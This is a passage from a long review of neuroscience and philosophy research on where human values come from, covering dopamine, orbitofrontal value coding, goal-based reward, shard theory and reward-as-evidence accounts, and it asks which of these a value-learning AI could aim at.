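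Later experiments complicate the match. In 2017 Yuji Takahashi and colleagues found that rats' dopamine neurons also responded when one flavour of milk replaced another that the rats liked equally. The formula gives an error of zero for this swap, so the neurons seem to register surprises about what the reward is as well as how good it is. In 2022 Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues proposed that dopamine instead helps an animal look back for the cause of an important event. They gave mice sugar water at random times and found that dopamine release grew with experience, which is hard to explain if dopamine only signals surprise. Lechen Qian and colleagues defended the prediction-error account in 2025 with new experiments on mice. The formula explained their results once the model's states matched what a mouse could plausibly keep track of.

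Even if dopamine matched prediction error perfectly, it wouldn't measure what someone values. A woman who gets the coffee she expects every morning has no prediction error when she drinks it, but she may care about it a great deal. Dopamine also contributes to wanting, which raises separate problems. The reward itself, r, is a better candidate for what she values, but the formula takes r as given. O'Reilly, Hazy and colleagues (2014), in *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain*, also object that dopamine-based models treat the organism as "a purely reactive recipient of rewards and punishments" and neglect its goals.

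### The case for a single scale

People trade food against money, and money against safety or leisure. Many neuroscientists think the brain does this by giving every option a number on one internal scale, a "common currency", and picking the highest. Researchers have mostly looked for this scale in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes.

The best-known evidence comes from *Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex encode economic value* (Padoa-Schioppa and Assad, 2006), a study of monkeys choosing between juices. The monkeys generally preferred grape juice to apple juice but chose apple when offered enough of it. In an example from the Harvard Gazette's *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex, and neuroeconomics* (2007), a monkey that chooses one unit of grape and three units of apple equally often values grape three times as much as apple. Some neurons tracked the value of one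 particular offer, others which juice the monkey chose, and others the value of the chosen offer, whichever juice it was. A neuron of this last kind should respond equally to one unit of grape and three units of apple.

Brain scans of people support the same conclusion. *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* (Sripada, 2026) reviews studies in which activity in the same few regions rose with the value of food, money, attractive faces and even moral outcomes. This activity also helped predict the rates at which people traded such goods.

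Brain activity that correlates with value may still play no part in choosing. To test whether the orbitofrontal cortex does, Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, offered two monkeys one juice and then another, and passed a weak current through the region on half the trials. In their earlier experiments, stronger currents had biased choices, as if they changed what an offer was worth. The weak current didn't change the average exchange rate between the juices, but it made choices more erratic when applied during the second offer. It had no such effect during the first offer, when the monkeys couldn't yet compare the two, so the researchers concluded that the region helps to compare values.

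Switching the region off has given mixed results. In *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* (2020), it disrupted the mice's choices, and they fell back on habits such as repeating their last choice or licking on one side. But *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (2018) reports no such effect in rats. The two experiments used different species and targeted different parts of the region, so they don't directly contradict each other.

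### The case against

Hayden and Niv (2021) accept in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* that the brain can calculate values when it has to, but doubt that it usually does. They compare the brain to a swarm of bees choosing a nest. Sites differ in about 20 ways that matter, such as size and exposure to wind, but each scout checks only three or four of them, and poorly. Scouts that find a good site recruit others until one site wins. A biologist who recorded the scouts' signals would find that the signals correlate with site quality, even though no bee has calculated any site's overall value.

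The recordings also fit a single scale less neatly than they first appear to. In an early experiment, neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. This suggests that they encode which option is preferred, not how much each is worth. Most neurons in the region show no relationship with value at all, and some fire less as value rises. If an experiment uses only a few rewards, neurons that merely identify each reward will sometimes fire most for the best one by chance, and so appear to encode value. Witkowski, Henein and colleagues found that the human orbitofrontal cortex represents which particular reward is coming (*Identity-specific reward expectations in orbitofrontal cortex guide goal-directed choices*, 2026).

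An agent can also learn what to do without learning what its options are worth. Suppose four actions bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. Some algorithms make an action more likely when it turns out better than expected. Such an algorithm may end up always choosing the third action, with a weight of 1 on it and 0 on the others. Nobody could tell from these weights that the fourth action is just as good, or that the second is better than the first.

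Hayden and Niv describe a 2015 experiment in which people seem to have learned which options to choose without storing their expected payoffs. Participants learned which of two options won more often, and which of two others lost less often. When they later had to choose between the worse of the winning options and the better of the losing ones, they tended to pick the losing option. Anyone who had stored the expected payoffs would have picked the winning option. But the losing option had been the right choice in its original pair, so participants were used to choosing it.

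Sripada replies that these algorithms still need a common scale while they learn, because the agent can only judge whether an action turned out well by adding up everything that followed, including food, safety and company. This is a good point about the algorithms, but it helps little with reading a person's values from their brain. The scale may have shaped the person's habits years ago without leaving a record of how much they value each option.

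Recent recordings support Hayden and Niv's account of how choices happen. Perkins and Rich (2025), in *Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values*, had two monkeys choose between drinks that differed in sweetness and probability of delivery, with each attribute shown by a separate bar on a screen. Of 322 neurons, only about 10% at any time tracked both attributes of the chosen drink the way a signal of overall value would, while 20% to 30% tracked just one. When a monkey looked at a bar, neurons responded to the attribute it showed, but less strongly if the other drink was better on that attribute. The neurons seemed to compare the drinks on each attribute separately.

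The monkeys' orbitofrontal neurons mostly didn't combine sweetness and probability into a single value, though showing the two as separate bars may have encouraged this, and neurons elsewhere might combine them. A weighted sum of the two still described the monkeys' choices well, so an observer could fit a good utility function to an animal even if its orbitofrontal neurons mostly don't calculate one.

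### Rewards as progress toward goals

Juechems and Summerfield question where rewards come from in the first place. A video game awards points, but nothing in nature tells an animal how many points an apple is worth. In *Where does value come from?* (2019), Juechems and Summerfield call this the reward paradox, and they propose that people generate rewards themselves by measuring their progress toward goals. A goal might be enough water, financial security or a career as a lawyer. If d is the distance between a person's current state and her goals, then

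reward = d(before) − d(after).

Suppose a hiker is 3 units short of food and 4 units short of water. If we combine the two shortfalls as in Pythagoras' theorem, her distance from her goal is √(3² + 4²) = 5. Drinking two units of water reduces it to √(3² + 2²) ≈ 3.6, a reward of 1.4, while two units of food would bring a reward of only 0.9. Once she has drunk all the water she needs, two more units would take her past her goal and increase the distance from 3 to 3.6, a reward of −0.6, so no fixed number represents what water is worth to her.

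Juechems and colleagues tested a version of this theory by having people stock a virtual zoo with lions and elephants. Each zoo paid according to whichever animal it had fewer of, so someone with two lions and six elephants earned two units. People's choices depended about equally on how many animals were on offer and on which animal they were short of. Activity in one part of the prefrontal cortex reflected how much a choice corrected the imbalance, regardless of the total number of animals. But the payment rule made balance profitable, so the experiment doesn't show that people seek balance among their own goals. Juechems and Summerfield also acknowledge that the lions and elephants were eventually converted into money.

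Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed too. Juechems and Summerfield cite a 1997 study in which New York taxi drivers tended to go home once they had earned a target amount, even on busy days. Henry Farber later analyzed far more trips and found that drivers mostly work longer when they can earn more.

The theory also needs to explain where goals come from. If people choose goals because they are rewarding, and rewards are progress toward goals, the explanation is circular. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that some goals serve more basic needs and others come from friends or advertising, but they admit they don't know how people set goals. The source of a goal matters if, for example, a student wants to be a lawyer mainly because her parents expect it. Her progress toward law school may predict how hard she works without showing whether she cares about the law.

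### Observations that would separate the theories

Hayden and Niv suggest testing whether values add up. Suppose a monkey has learned that two symbols each stand for 0.1 ml of juice and that a third stands for 0.2 ml. It then sees the first two together for the first time. Neurons that encode value on a common scale should respond to the pair as they do to the third symbol, while neurons that identify particular symbols need not. The second 0.1 ml may be worth less to the monkey than the first, so it would be fairer to compare the pair with a single offer that the monkey treats as equally good. *Is the whole the sum of its parts?* (2025) compares bundles with single goods in 14 people, but its brain scans average over many thousands of neurons and can't show what individual neurons encode.

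Another test is to change someone's preferences without changing what the options are worth. Directing people's attention to a snack, for example, can make them choose it more often. If activity in the orbitofrontal cortex signaled value, it should stay the same, but Hayden and Niv cite evidence that it changes, as a signal of preference would. A defender of the common scale could reply that the attention made the snack worth more to them. Ruling this out would require a measure of value that is independent of preference, and Hayden and Niv doubt that one is possible.

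A common scale is harder to distinguish from progress toward goals, because Sripada's version lets the value of water depend on thirst, and the hiker's distance is itself a single number. The theories differ more clearly on whether the brain tracks each need separately and lets the most urgent one determine the choice. Experimenters could test this by offering the same drink while varying a person's other needs, and checking whether neurons track each need separately up to the decision.

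As with choices, a scale found in Bob's brain could predict that he will eat the biscuits without representing what he cares about.

### Butlin's argument

In *AI Alignment and Human Reward* (2021), the philosopher Patrick Butlin asks whether an AI serving someone should aim at the reward function from which that person learns their other values.

1. A set of someone's values is a good target only if a life that scored highly on it would be good for them.
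2. A person's reward function is their innate disposition to treat stimuli as valuable for the purpose of learning.
3. Food, sex and some social interactions score positively on this function, and injury and illness score negatively.
4. A life with high reward would therefore contain plenty of food, good relationships and little physical suffering.
5. Making progress in learning is also rewarding, so such a life would include knowledge and growing abilities as well.
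6. A life with high reward would therefore be good in most of the ways that matter.

The first premise is about what is good for a person, which may differ from what they would endorse. Butlin judges this using a list of goods that philosophers have defended, including pleasure, friendship, virtue, knowledge and achievement.

The word "innate" in the second premise separates the reward function from everything people learn to value, such as ice cream, books and particular friends. Without that word, these learned values would count as part of the reward function too, because they can themselves teach people to value further things. Butlin regards the reward function as a person's most fundamental values, because the others depend on it and on circumstances. But coming first in learning doesn't make a value more important. A father's love for his daughter may have grown out of an innate response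 to babies' faces, but he still wouldn't trade her for a stream of other babies' faces.

The argument infers good relationships from high social reward, which assumes that only real relationships bring it. If smiles and praise are enough, a person surrounded by paid flatterers could get just as much. The fifth premise, based on psychologists' evidence that people explore, play and pursue goals for their own sake, is used to answer the objection that a life of high reward would be comfortable but empty. However, someone could spend decades making steady progress on trivial puzzles. The argument also leaves out virtue, unless being kind or honest is innately rewarding.

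Butlin also gives three reasons for pessimism. In standard reinforcement learning, the reward arrives from outside the agent, like points in a game, but people generate reward signals inside their own brains. If the agent is only the part of the brain that receives these signals, then electrical stimulation could give it a life of very high reward. In a 1954 experiment, James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would repeatedly press a lever to stimulate parts of their own brains.

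Even if stimulation bypasses the reward function, which assigns values to things like food and company, the function can still assign value to imitations of them. Butlin defines it over stimuli, which are easy to fake. An innate liking for sweetness responds to a calorie-free sweetener as it does to sugar. This may be an advantage for Bob's diet, but the function would also value a convincing imitation of a friend as it values the friend.

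Another problem is that nobody is sure how reward relates to pleasure. If they are the same, every very pleasant life is highly rewarding, including one of simulated experiences. This doesn't follow if pleasure is only a signal of reward or one kind of reward.

Finally, people may not have a single reward function. Most researchers agree that several systems in the brain learn values, such as one that forms habits and one that plans ahead. These systems could share one reward function, but if each has its own, an assistant would have to choose between them. And if Juechems and Summerfield are right about goals, people may not have reward functions in the standard sense.

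Aronowitz argues that even rewards and learned values together would not capture everything a person values, because people also express values in how they divide up their options. She imagines Masha, who grew up as a religious Jew and became an atheist. Masha no longer believes in separating meat from dairy, but she still plans lunch by choosing between the two, rather than by deciding whether to have something spicy. Aronowitz concludes that Masha still values aspects of her former life. Knowing how Masha divides her options would help someone predict her lunch, but if she says it's only a habit, it is hard to see why an assistant should treat it as something she cares about.

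### The experience machine

Butlin uses a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick to check whether a proposed set of values is a good target. In 1974 Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while they floated in a tank. Once inside, they would believe it was all real. Nozick expected people to refuse to plug in for life, and inferred that they care about more than how their lives feel from the inside. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 77% said they would not enter the machine and 13% said they would.

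People may refuse for other reasons, though. They may distrust the machine, or they may prefer whatever they already have, a tendency called status quo bias. In 2010 Felipe De Brigard tested this by reversing the question. He asked students to imagine learning that they had been living in a machine all along, and to choose whether to stay or return to reality. Nearly nine in ten chose to stay when their real life was in a maximum-security prison. About half chose to stay when they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, or when they knew nothing about their real life.

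These answers are hard to explain if people care only about contact with reality, since most of the "prisoners" gave it up. But they don't show that people care only about experience, since about half of those who knew nothing about their real life chose it with no reason to expect it to be more pleasant.

In De Brigard's version, life in the machine is the status quo, so status quo bias favours staying in it. In 2014, Dan Weijers tried to remove this bias by asking people to choose for a stranger who had spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. In his version 55% chose the machine, while 84% refused it in a version closer to Nozick's. Status quo bias probably explains much of that difference, but people may also give more weight to comfort when choosing for someone else than for themselves.

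If reward is pleasure, or a signal that a machine could produce directly, then a well-tuned machine would give everyone more reward than any real life could, and an assistant that aimed at reward would connect everyone to one. In Weijers's survey, almost half would object to this even for a stranger with no attachment to the real life or the machine life. They could be wrong about what is good for the stranger, which is Butlin's standard, and a survey can't settle that. But a reward function that doesn't depend on whether a friend is real would leave out something many people say they care about, even if their rewards are good evidence of their other values.

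## Values as concepts that have become linked to reward

If a reward function treats a convincing imitation of a friend the same as the real friend, it can't capture everything a person cares about, but it may help explain how she came to care about friends. Sotala proposes that values are concepts, such as friendship, health or honesty, which group situations that have brought a person reward and which the person then values for their own sake.

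### How a concept becomes a value

In this account, animals evolved to pursue rewards like food because they couldn't directly pursue having more descendants. Satinder Singh and colleagues called a reward function optimal if learning to pursue it gives an animal the highest average evolutionary fitness across all the environments it might be born into.

Such a function can reward actions that are useless at the time. In one of Singh's simulations, agents could do nothing to improve their fitness during the first half of their lives. The optimal function still rewarded them for practising simple actions they would later need as parts of more complicated ones. Sotala thinks this may be why people enjoy play and exploration for their own sake.

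The next step is to group similar situations and treat them alike, because an animal rarely meets exactly the same situation twice. Suppose a girl's grandmother always hugs her at the front door, and the car, the garden gate and the bus stop on the corner all lead to that door within a minute or two. Sotala would expect the girl to form a concept that covers all three places, something like "nearly at Grandma's", and to store it close to her concept of being hugged.

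As evidence, he cites a DeepMind program that learned to play 49 Atari games. In *Space Invaders*, it represented screens similarly if their expected scores were similar, even when they looked different, and it represented screens that looked alike differently if their expected scores differed. This shows that a learner can organise its concepts around reward. But the program's only task was to score points, whereas people also have concepts like "prime number" and "Tuesday" that probably owe little to reward.

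Finally, Sotala suggests that the pleasant or unpleasant feeling attached to a concept encodes at least part of its value, in the technical sense of the reward it is expected to lead to. The girl at the bus stop doesn't have to calculate this, because being there already feels good. Two studies fit this idea. High-school students' feelings about the images they connected with health-related behaviours predicted how much they engaged in those behaviours. Among American adults, feelings about nuclear power predicted support for it, even after accounting for their general worldview. Both results are correlations, though, and people who support nuclear power for other reasons may come to feel warmly about it.

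Feelings should also spread from a concept to whatever leads to it, as value does in reinforcement learning. Sotala's example is a man afraid of snakes who turns down a trip to the zoo. He may later become anxious about any occasion where someone might invite him to the zoo, and then about whatever might lead to such an occasion. The pattern comes from a therapy book, not an experiment, so it shows that fear can spread, but not that it weakens with each step as discounted value does.

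### Values that outlive their rewards

Some concepts keep their appeal after the original reward is gone. Sotala calls these intrinsic values, and calls a value instrumental if it loses its appeal once it no longer leads to the reward. For example, a woman may have played the piano at first because her father praised her for it. Music has become an intrinsic value for her if she still loves playing twenty years after his death, but it was instrumental if she lost interest once he died.

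*Cultural Incentive Learning* (Rigoli and Lennon, 2025) describes an experiment that seems to show an intrinsic value forming in rats. The rats learned that a visual cue came before sugar water. The experimenters then gave them sugar water together with a chemical that made them ill, which normally puts rats off whatever they have just eaten. Afterwards, the rats still pressed a lever repeatedly when all it produced was the cue. Rigoli and Lennon conclude that the cue had become an end in itself.

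Another explanation is that the cue's value was out of date. The rats had learned that the sugar water was bad, but they had never seen the cue lead to something bad. Like the light the monkey learned to associate with juice, the cue would lose value only once the expected reward failed to arrive. To tell an intrinsic value from an outdated one, experimenters would have to keep presenting the cue alone and see whether its appeal levels off above zero.

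Sotala's account has trouble explaining how intrinsic values could last. If feelings encode a value function and the person keeps learning, anything that stops leading to reward should eventually stop feeling good. Rigoli and Lennon avoid this problem by adding acquired values to the reward function, so that playing the piano, for example, is rewarding whether or not anyone praises it.

Persistence is also weak evidence that a person cares about something. According to *“Wanting” versus “needing” related value*, pictures of cigarettes lead smokers to smoke more even after they have smoked as much as they want, and cues for M&Ms have the same effect on eating. Few smokers would call this persistent response to the pictures one of their values.

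### Rats that suddenly want salt

To guide action, feelings also have to change with a person's condition. For example, food should appeal more to someone who is hungry. Sotala cites work on salt-deprived rats as evidence that feelings do change like this, and *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013) reports a striking example.

Twelve rats learned that when a metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, a tube would squirt water three times as salty as the sea into their mouths. They began to shrink from the lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. A second lever was followed by sugar water, which they liked, and a third by neither. After giving at least 50 squirts of salt water, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that made their bodies react as if they were severely short of salt, which they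 had never been. The next day the levers appeared again, without any salt or sugar.

The rats went straight to the salt lever the first time it appeared, and sniffed and nibbled it. More than 80% of them also stuck out their tongues or licked their paws, as rats do when something tastes good. They were no keener on the sugar lever than before, and they still ignored the third lever. Once their salt levels had returned to normal, the salt lever lost much of its attraction, although they had not tasted the strong solution again.

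The result supports Sotala's claim that feelings depend on context, but it fits poorly with his definition of values as concepts that abstract over past rewards. The salt lever had only ever led to something disgusting. The rats must have remembered that it led to saltiness, and some innate mechanism must have made saltiness attractive when their bodies needed salt. At least some concepts therefore get their appeal from a new evaluation of what they predict, and not only from past rewards.

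Berridge and others describe this with a formula from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*. Leaving later rewards aside, the pull of a cue is its learned value plus log κ, where κ depends on the state of the body. In the rats' normal state, κ is 1 and log κ is 0, so a lever with a learned value of −2 has a pull of −2. If a shortage of salt raises κ to 150, log κ is about 5 and the pull becomes about +3. The formula adds log κ because multiplying −2 by a positive number could never make it positive. But κ has to rise for the salt lever and stay the same for the sugar lever, and the formula doesn't explain why. With a smaller κ, it could also have fitted rats that stayed afraid of the salt lever.

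*Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) instead models reward as depending on how far the body is from its balanced state, much as the hiker measured reward by how far she was from having enough food and water. This explains why salt in particular becomes rewarding, since only salt makes up the sodium shortage. On this account, the rats had valued a balanced body all along, rather than starting to value salt overnight.

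It is unclear how far the result extends beyond salt. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that when rats tasted salt, their dopamine neurons normally became less active, but became more active if the rats needed salt. It also suggests that salt may be the only food that can switch from punishing to rewarding. Milder changes are common. For example, *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* notes that water tastes better when someone is thirsty and warmth feels better when someone is cold.

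Rats also fail at tasks that look similar. Steven Byrnes's *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* describes an experiment in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. When they were later tested thirsty, they pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain. Rats that had already drunk sugar water while thirsty strongly preferred the lever. The first group apparently had to learn from experience that sugar water is especially good when they are thirsty.

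Byrnes thinks the main difference is timing. The salt arrived as soon as the lever went back into the wall, but the rats that worked for sugar water had to press, walk to a dispenser and open a flap. In a related experiment, rats that had only ever worked for food when hungry kept pressing the lever eagerly when they were full, but rarely opened the flap. In Byrnes's account, an animal's bodily needs affect how it evaluates what is about to happen, but it evaluates plans with more steps by how well similar plans turned out before. He admits that the evidence is hard to interpret, since the rats in the salt experiment may, for example, have been slightly short of salt at times earlier in their lives and generalised from that.

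Something similar happened to Anthony Dickinson, one of the psychologists behind this research. On holiday in Sicily, he ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine and was sick that evening. The next morning he was thirsty and set off to buy more watermelon. He didn't feel sick until he got close to the stalls, and he gagged when he put some in his mouth. The wine was presumably to blame, but he had come to associate the nausea with watermelon. Even so, the idea of watermelon still appealed to him from a distance. Anyone who mapped his values by recording the feeling attached to each concept would get a different result for watermelon depending on how close he was to it.

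### Moral feelings and inner conflict

Sotala also applies his account to morality, using work by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt. In 2001 Haidt discussed people's reactions to a story about an adult brother and sister who decide to have sex once, use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it and keep it secret. Most people immediately say this was wrong, then give reasons that the story ruled out, such as the risk of birth defects. Haidt concluded that moral judgements usually come from quick intuitions, and that people find reasons for them afterwards.

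Sotala describes a moral intuition as a strong feeling attached to a concept, such as incest. Part of the feeling about incest may be innate, since people who grow up together seem to develop an aversion to sex with each other. Culture can also contribute to such feelings. Haidt notes that temples in Orissa, India, have zones of increasing purity. Dogs and foreigners are allowed near the entrance, worshippers who have bathed may enter the courtyard, and only the priest may enter the inner sanctum. Someone who follows such rules all her life needs concepts that link each zone to the right behaviour, and these concepts may later make more abstract ideas of sacredness feel obvious.

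This explains why people find the siblings' behaviour wrong, but it could explain approval just as easily by assuming a different feeling. The account also works less well for judgements that depend less on feeling. Less emotional people tend to choose whatever produces the best overall result in moral dilemmas, and Sotala says his account would not have predicted this known result. He also found it too vague to make new predictions.

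Intuitions can also conflict. In Haidt's example, abortion may feel wrong to someone thinking about the fetus and right when the same person thinks about the woman. People then go back and forth, building a case for each side, until one side feels right. Sotala suggests that a machine could predict the outcome by simulating this process. But he points out that settling one dilemma may weaken the intuitions on the losing side, which then count for less in the next dilemma. The same person could therefore end up with different values depending on which dilemma they faced first, and a complete record of their present feelings wouldn't show which set is really theirs.

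The account has even more trouble with conflicts between a value and an urge. It can describe a drug addict's wish to quit as a bad feeling about being a drug user, or a good feeling about quitting. Sotala admits that this description doesn't fully explain why the addict takes the drug anyway. He suggests adding separate mental systems for short-term and long-term reward, with the short-term system sometimes overriding the other. This would adequately describe Bob's evenings with the biscuits, but someone would still have to specify when each system controls behaviour.

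### Shard theory

Other theorists agree that rewards shape values but disagree about how. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) summarises a theory by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, in which values are "shards", or influences on decisions that become active in particular contexts. For example, if a woman tells a joke and finds her friend's smile rewarding, her brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet her friend or to tell the joke. After many such occasions, she has a "friendship shard" that pushes her toward similar choices in similar situations.

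In this model, reward strengthens the thoughts that came before it, so the woman needn't represent reward or aim to get more of it. This helps explain why someone might refuse the experience machine. A shard that formed through time with real friends makes a person favour plans that involve seeing them, and the prospect of more reward from a machine may not activate it.

The theory also makes conflict between a person's values unsurprising. Bob may choose differently in the kitchen at nine in the evening than when he writes his shopping list, because a biscuit shard is active in the first situation and a health shard in the second. However, a modeller who can add a shard for every situation can fit anything Bob does. The theory rules out behaviour only if it also limits how far a shard's influence spreads beyond the situations in which it formed. It also doesn't specify which shard an assistant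 should act on.

*Shard Theory* (ErisApprentice, 2024) accepts that the emphasis on context fits what psychologists know about conditioning, but argues that it leaves out top-down influences, which may make value learning less local. For example, a man who reads that his favourite brand of chocolate relies on child labour may stop wanting it at home, at work and at the cinema all at once, without any bad experience of eating it.

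### Reward as evidence

Changes like this are central to Wentworth and Lorell's (2024) proposal in *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*. They start by noting that people talk as if they can be wrong about their own values. Someone who says "I thought I wanted to be a lawyer, but then I tried it" is describing a mistaken belief, not just a changed urge. They propose that rewards are the evidence from which people learn what they value.

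In their example, someone tries escamoles, a Mexican dish, enjoys them and concludes that they are good. She then learns that they are ant larvae, imagines them squirming, feels disgusted and lowers her opinion. Next she hears that they are very healthy. She already believes that she values health, so she raises her opinion again without feeling anything in particular. Finally, she reflects that she has an innate aversion to eating insects, decides that this explains some of her disgust, and gives the disgust less weight.

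Statisticians call the last step "explaining away." Suppose she initially sees a 30% chance that eating insects really goes against her values and, separately, a 50% chance that she has an innate aversion to it. Either would be enough to disgust her. The probability that at least one is true is 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65, so feeling disgust raises the probability that eating insects goes against her values from 30% to 0.3 / 0.65, or about 46%. If she then becomes certain that she has the innate aversion, the disgust is no longer evidence about her values, and the probability falls back to 30%.

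A reader of the post raised the case of a sadist who feels good whenever he hurts someone, but rejects cruelty and avoids it. If reward is evidence of what he values, he has a lot of evidence that he values hurting people. The reply from Wentworth and Lorell's side is that his pleasure could come from an innate sadistic response or from actually valuing other people's pain. Once he is confident that he has the innate response, he should think it less likely that he values the pain.

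This reply shows why his pleasure needn't count for much, but not why he rejects cruelty. As with the escamoles, explaining away his pleasure can at most return him to the probability he started with. His evidence against valuing cruelty has to come from elsewhere, perhaps from his horror at seeing a victim's face. The reply also treats an innate response as an alternative to a value. But a father's tenderness toward his daughter may be partly innate too, and nobody would tell him to discount it for that reason, so something besides a feeling's origin has to determine whether it counts.

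A follow-up post, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, explains what beliefs about values refer to. Harry Potter doesn't exist, but readers can still learn about him and predict what he will do, because thousands of pages are easier to summarise as descriptions of one boy. Similarly, the post argues, a person's values are whatever consistent scheme best summarises the rewards they receive. It acknowledges that this could turn out to be false, because someone's rewards might not fit any such scheme.

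The idea gives a way to tell a change in values from a discovery about existing ones. If a woman's rewards follow one pattern before she has children and another afterwards, two schemes summarise them better than one, so her values have changed. If a man finds that he is too squeamish to mistreat others to gain power, and always would have been, he has learned something about himself without his values changing. One commenter said that salt-starved rats value a balanced body throughout. The reply was that this is right if that description summarises the rats' rewards better than a change in values does.

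The sadist's rewards are a problem for this test too. His pleasure in cruelty is regular and predictable, so a summary of his values would be more accurate if it included cruelty. The post deals with drugs by comparing a drug rush to a television whose screen has half gone blue, which the viewer blames on the set, not the programme. Byrnes objected in the comments that some people think a drug is wonderful and plan to take it again. Whether they treat the rush as a fault or a discovery seems to depend on whether they like the idea of themselves taking the drug. If so, the person's approval determines which rewards count as evidence, and that approval also has to be explained.

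### Learning values from other people

People also acquire values from rewards they never receive. Rigoli and Lennon describe a study in which some children saw a cue and then a reward after performing an action correctly, while others only watched this happen. Later, both groups were more likely to do something that made the cue appear, even without a reward, than children who had seen neither the cue nor the reward.

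Imitation alone may be enough for someone to acquire a value. In another study, children aged three to five received a plastic disc for correct answers, which at first did not improve their performance. After they watched other children receive discs, without being able to see what those children were doing, the discs did improve their performance. Rigoli and Lennon infer that the children thought their peers wanted the discs and adopted the same goal. But the children may instead have concluded that discs were useful for something, such as swapping for toys, in which case they would have learned a fact about discs without acquiring a new value.

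Rigoli and Lennon raise the same question about someone who copies a celebrity's haircut. That person may have come to like the haircut itself, or may only want to be admired. According to Rigoli and Lennon, nobody yet knows when this kind of imitation leads people to value new things for their own sake.

Their theory is mainly about how culture directs such learning. The structure of a society determines which behaviour brings reward or punishment, and therefore which values people acquire. A medieval French serf whose lord punished disobedience might come to value obedience for its own sake. When circumstances change, new experiences push people toward new values, while their tendency to imitate the majority slows the change. Some historians argue that the Black Death, by killing about a third of Europe's population, gave the surviving peasants more bargaining power, and that they then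 came to want freedom and revolted repeatedly to get it. Rigoli and Lennon take this as an example of a new value. But it is hard to tell from the revolts whether peasants had begun to value freedom or had always valued it and now saw a chance to win it.

### Values in how people divide up their options

All these theories tie values to rewards in some way, but Aronowitz also finds values in how people divide up their options. For example, Masha has left her religion but still sees lunch as a choice between meat and dairy. She also still separates the Sabbath from the rest of the week and counts days from sunset.

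Aronowitz's argument has roughly four steps.

1. How people divide up their options carries information about values that their current rewards don't contain.
2. This information has causes that make sense, such as a person's upbringing, and isn't random.
3. If the divisions merely reflected current rewards, an observer could work them out from those rewards.
4. The best explanation is therefore that the divisions are themselves part of what the person values.

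She illustrates the third step with robots in a hedge maze. A robot that trims hedges needs to distinguish tall hedges from short ones, a robot that finds its way out needs only a floor plan, and a robot that clears the paths needs to know how heavy each obstacle is. The designer chose these distinctions to suit each robot's goal, so they only reflect those goals. People's distinctions also have other sources. In one study, French and German speakers watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began. The French speakers more often marked a new event when someone changed direction, which matches a difference in how the two languages use verbs of motion.

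This evidence seems to weaken the argument as much as it supports it. An observer can infer the hedge trimmer's goal from its distinctions because the designer derived those distinctions from the goal. If people's distinctions also come from grammar, architecture and habit, they are a less reliable guide to what people value. French speakers' distinctions, for example, give little reason to think that they care more about turning corners. Aronowitz also says she knows of no study testing whether people's past values shape how they divide up their options today.

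Aronowitz's best support comes from the idea that caring about someone partly consists in paying attention to the right things. A father who says he cares about his daughter, but never thinks to ask whether a holiday would suit her, arguably cares less than he says. Aronowitz applies this idea to Hamza, who always picks the option he thinks is best for birds from those he compares. When he buys windows, he compares only single and double glazing, although he knows that a visible coating protects birds much better. She considers him ambivalent about birds, and says he could resolve this either by changing how he divides up his options or by caring less about birds.

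If this happened once, it would look more like a mistake. Hamza would probably be grateful if the shop assistant mentioned the coating, which suggests that he cares about birds and forgot to ask. If the reminder annoyed him, or he kept forgetting after many reminders, it would make more sense to call him ambivalent.

### An experiment to tell them apart

The theories disagree about what weakens an attachment. The table lists predictions that seem to follow from each theory, though none of the theorists stated them in quite this way.

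| Theory | What reward does | What should weaken the attachment |
|---|---|---|
| Sotala | Gives a concept a good feeling | Losing the reward, unless the value has become intrinsic |
| Shard theory | Strengthens the thoughts that led to it | Moving to an unfamiliar setting |
| Wentworth and Lorell | Provides evidence of what one values | Learning that the reward had another cause |
| Rigoli and Lennon | Turns whatever comes before it into an end | New experiences, or seeing others lose interest |

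Suppose volunteers agreed to drink an unfamiliar tea in a laboratory every day for a month, knowing it might contain a harmless additive that makes people feel good. Researchers would then remove the additive and divide the volunteers into four groups. One would learn that the additive had caused the good feeling, another would receive the tea at home, a third would see other volunteers give it up, and a fourth would carry on as before. Before anyone tasted the tea without the additive, the researchers would measure how much effort each person would make to get a cup.

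If Wentworth and Lorell are right, the first group should lose the most interest. Shard theory predicts the largest drop in the second group, and Rigoli and Lennon's theory predicts a drop in the third. The fourth group would have to keep drinking the tea for months to show whether any liking for it had become intrinsic. The results might still be ambiguous, because learning about the additive could itself be disappointing. That disappointment would be a new negative reward, which could explain a loss of interest under any of the theories.

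Testing Aronowitz's view would take a different experiment. Researchers could recruit people who have left a religion with dietary laws and people who never had one, all of whom now say the same things about those laws, and record the questions they ask themselves when planning a meal. This would show whether old values leave traces in how people divide up their options. To find out whether the traces are still values, the researchers could ask Masha to plan her lunches by spiciness instead. If she switches and never misses the old way, it was probably a habit. If she minds, the old way matters to her, but Sotala could count this as an ordinary value because her minding is a feeling about a concept.

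## Liking and wanting

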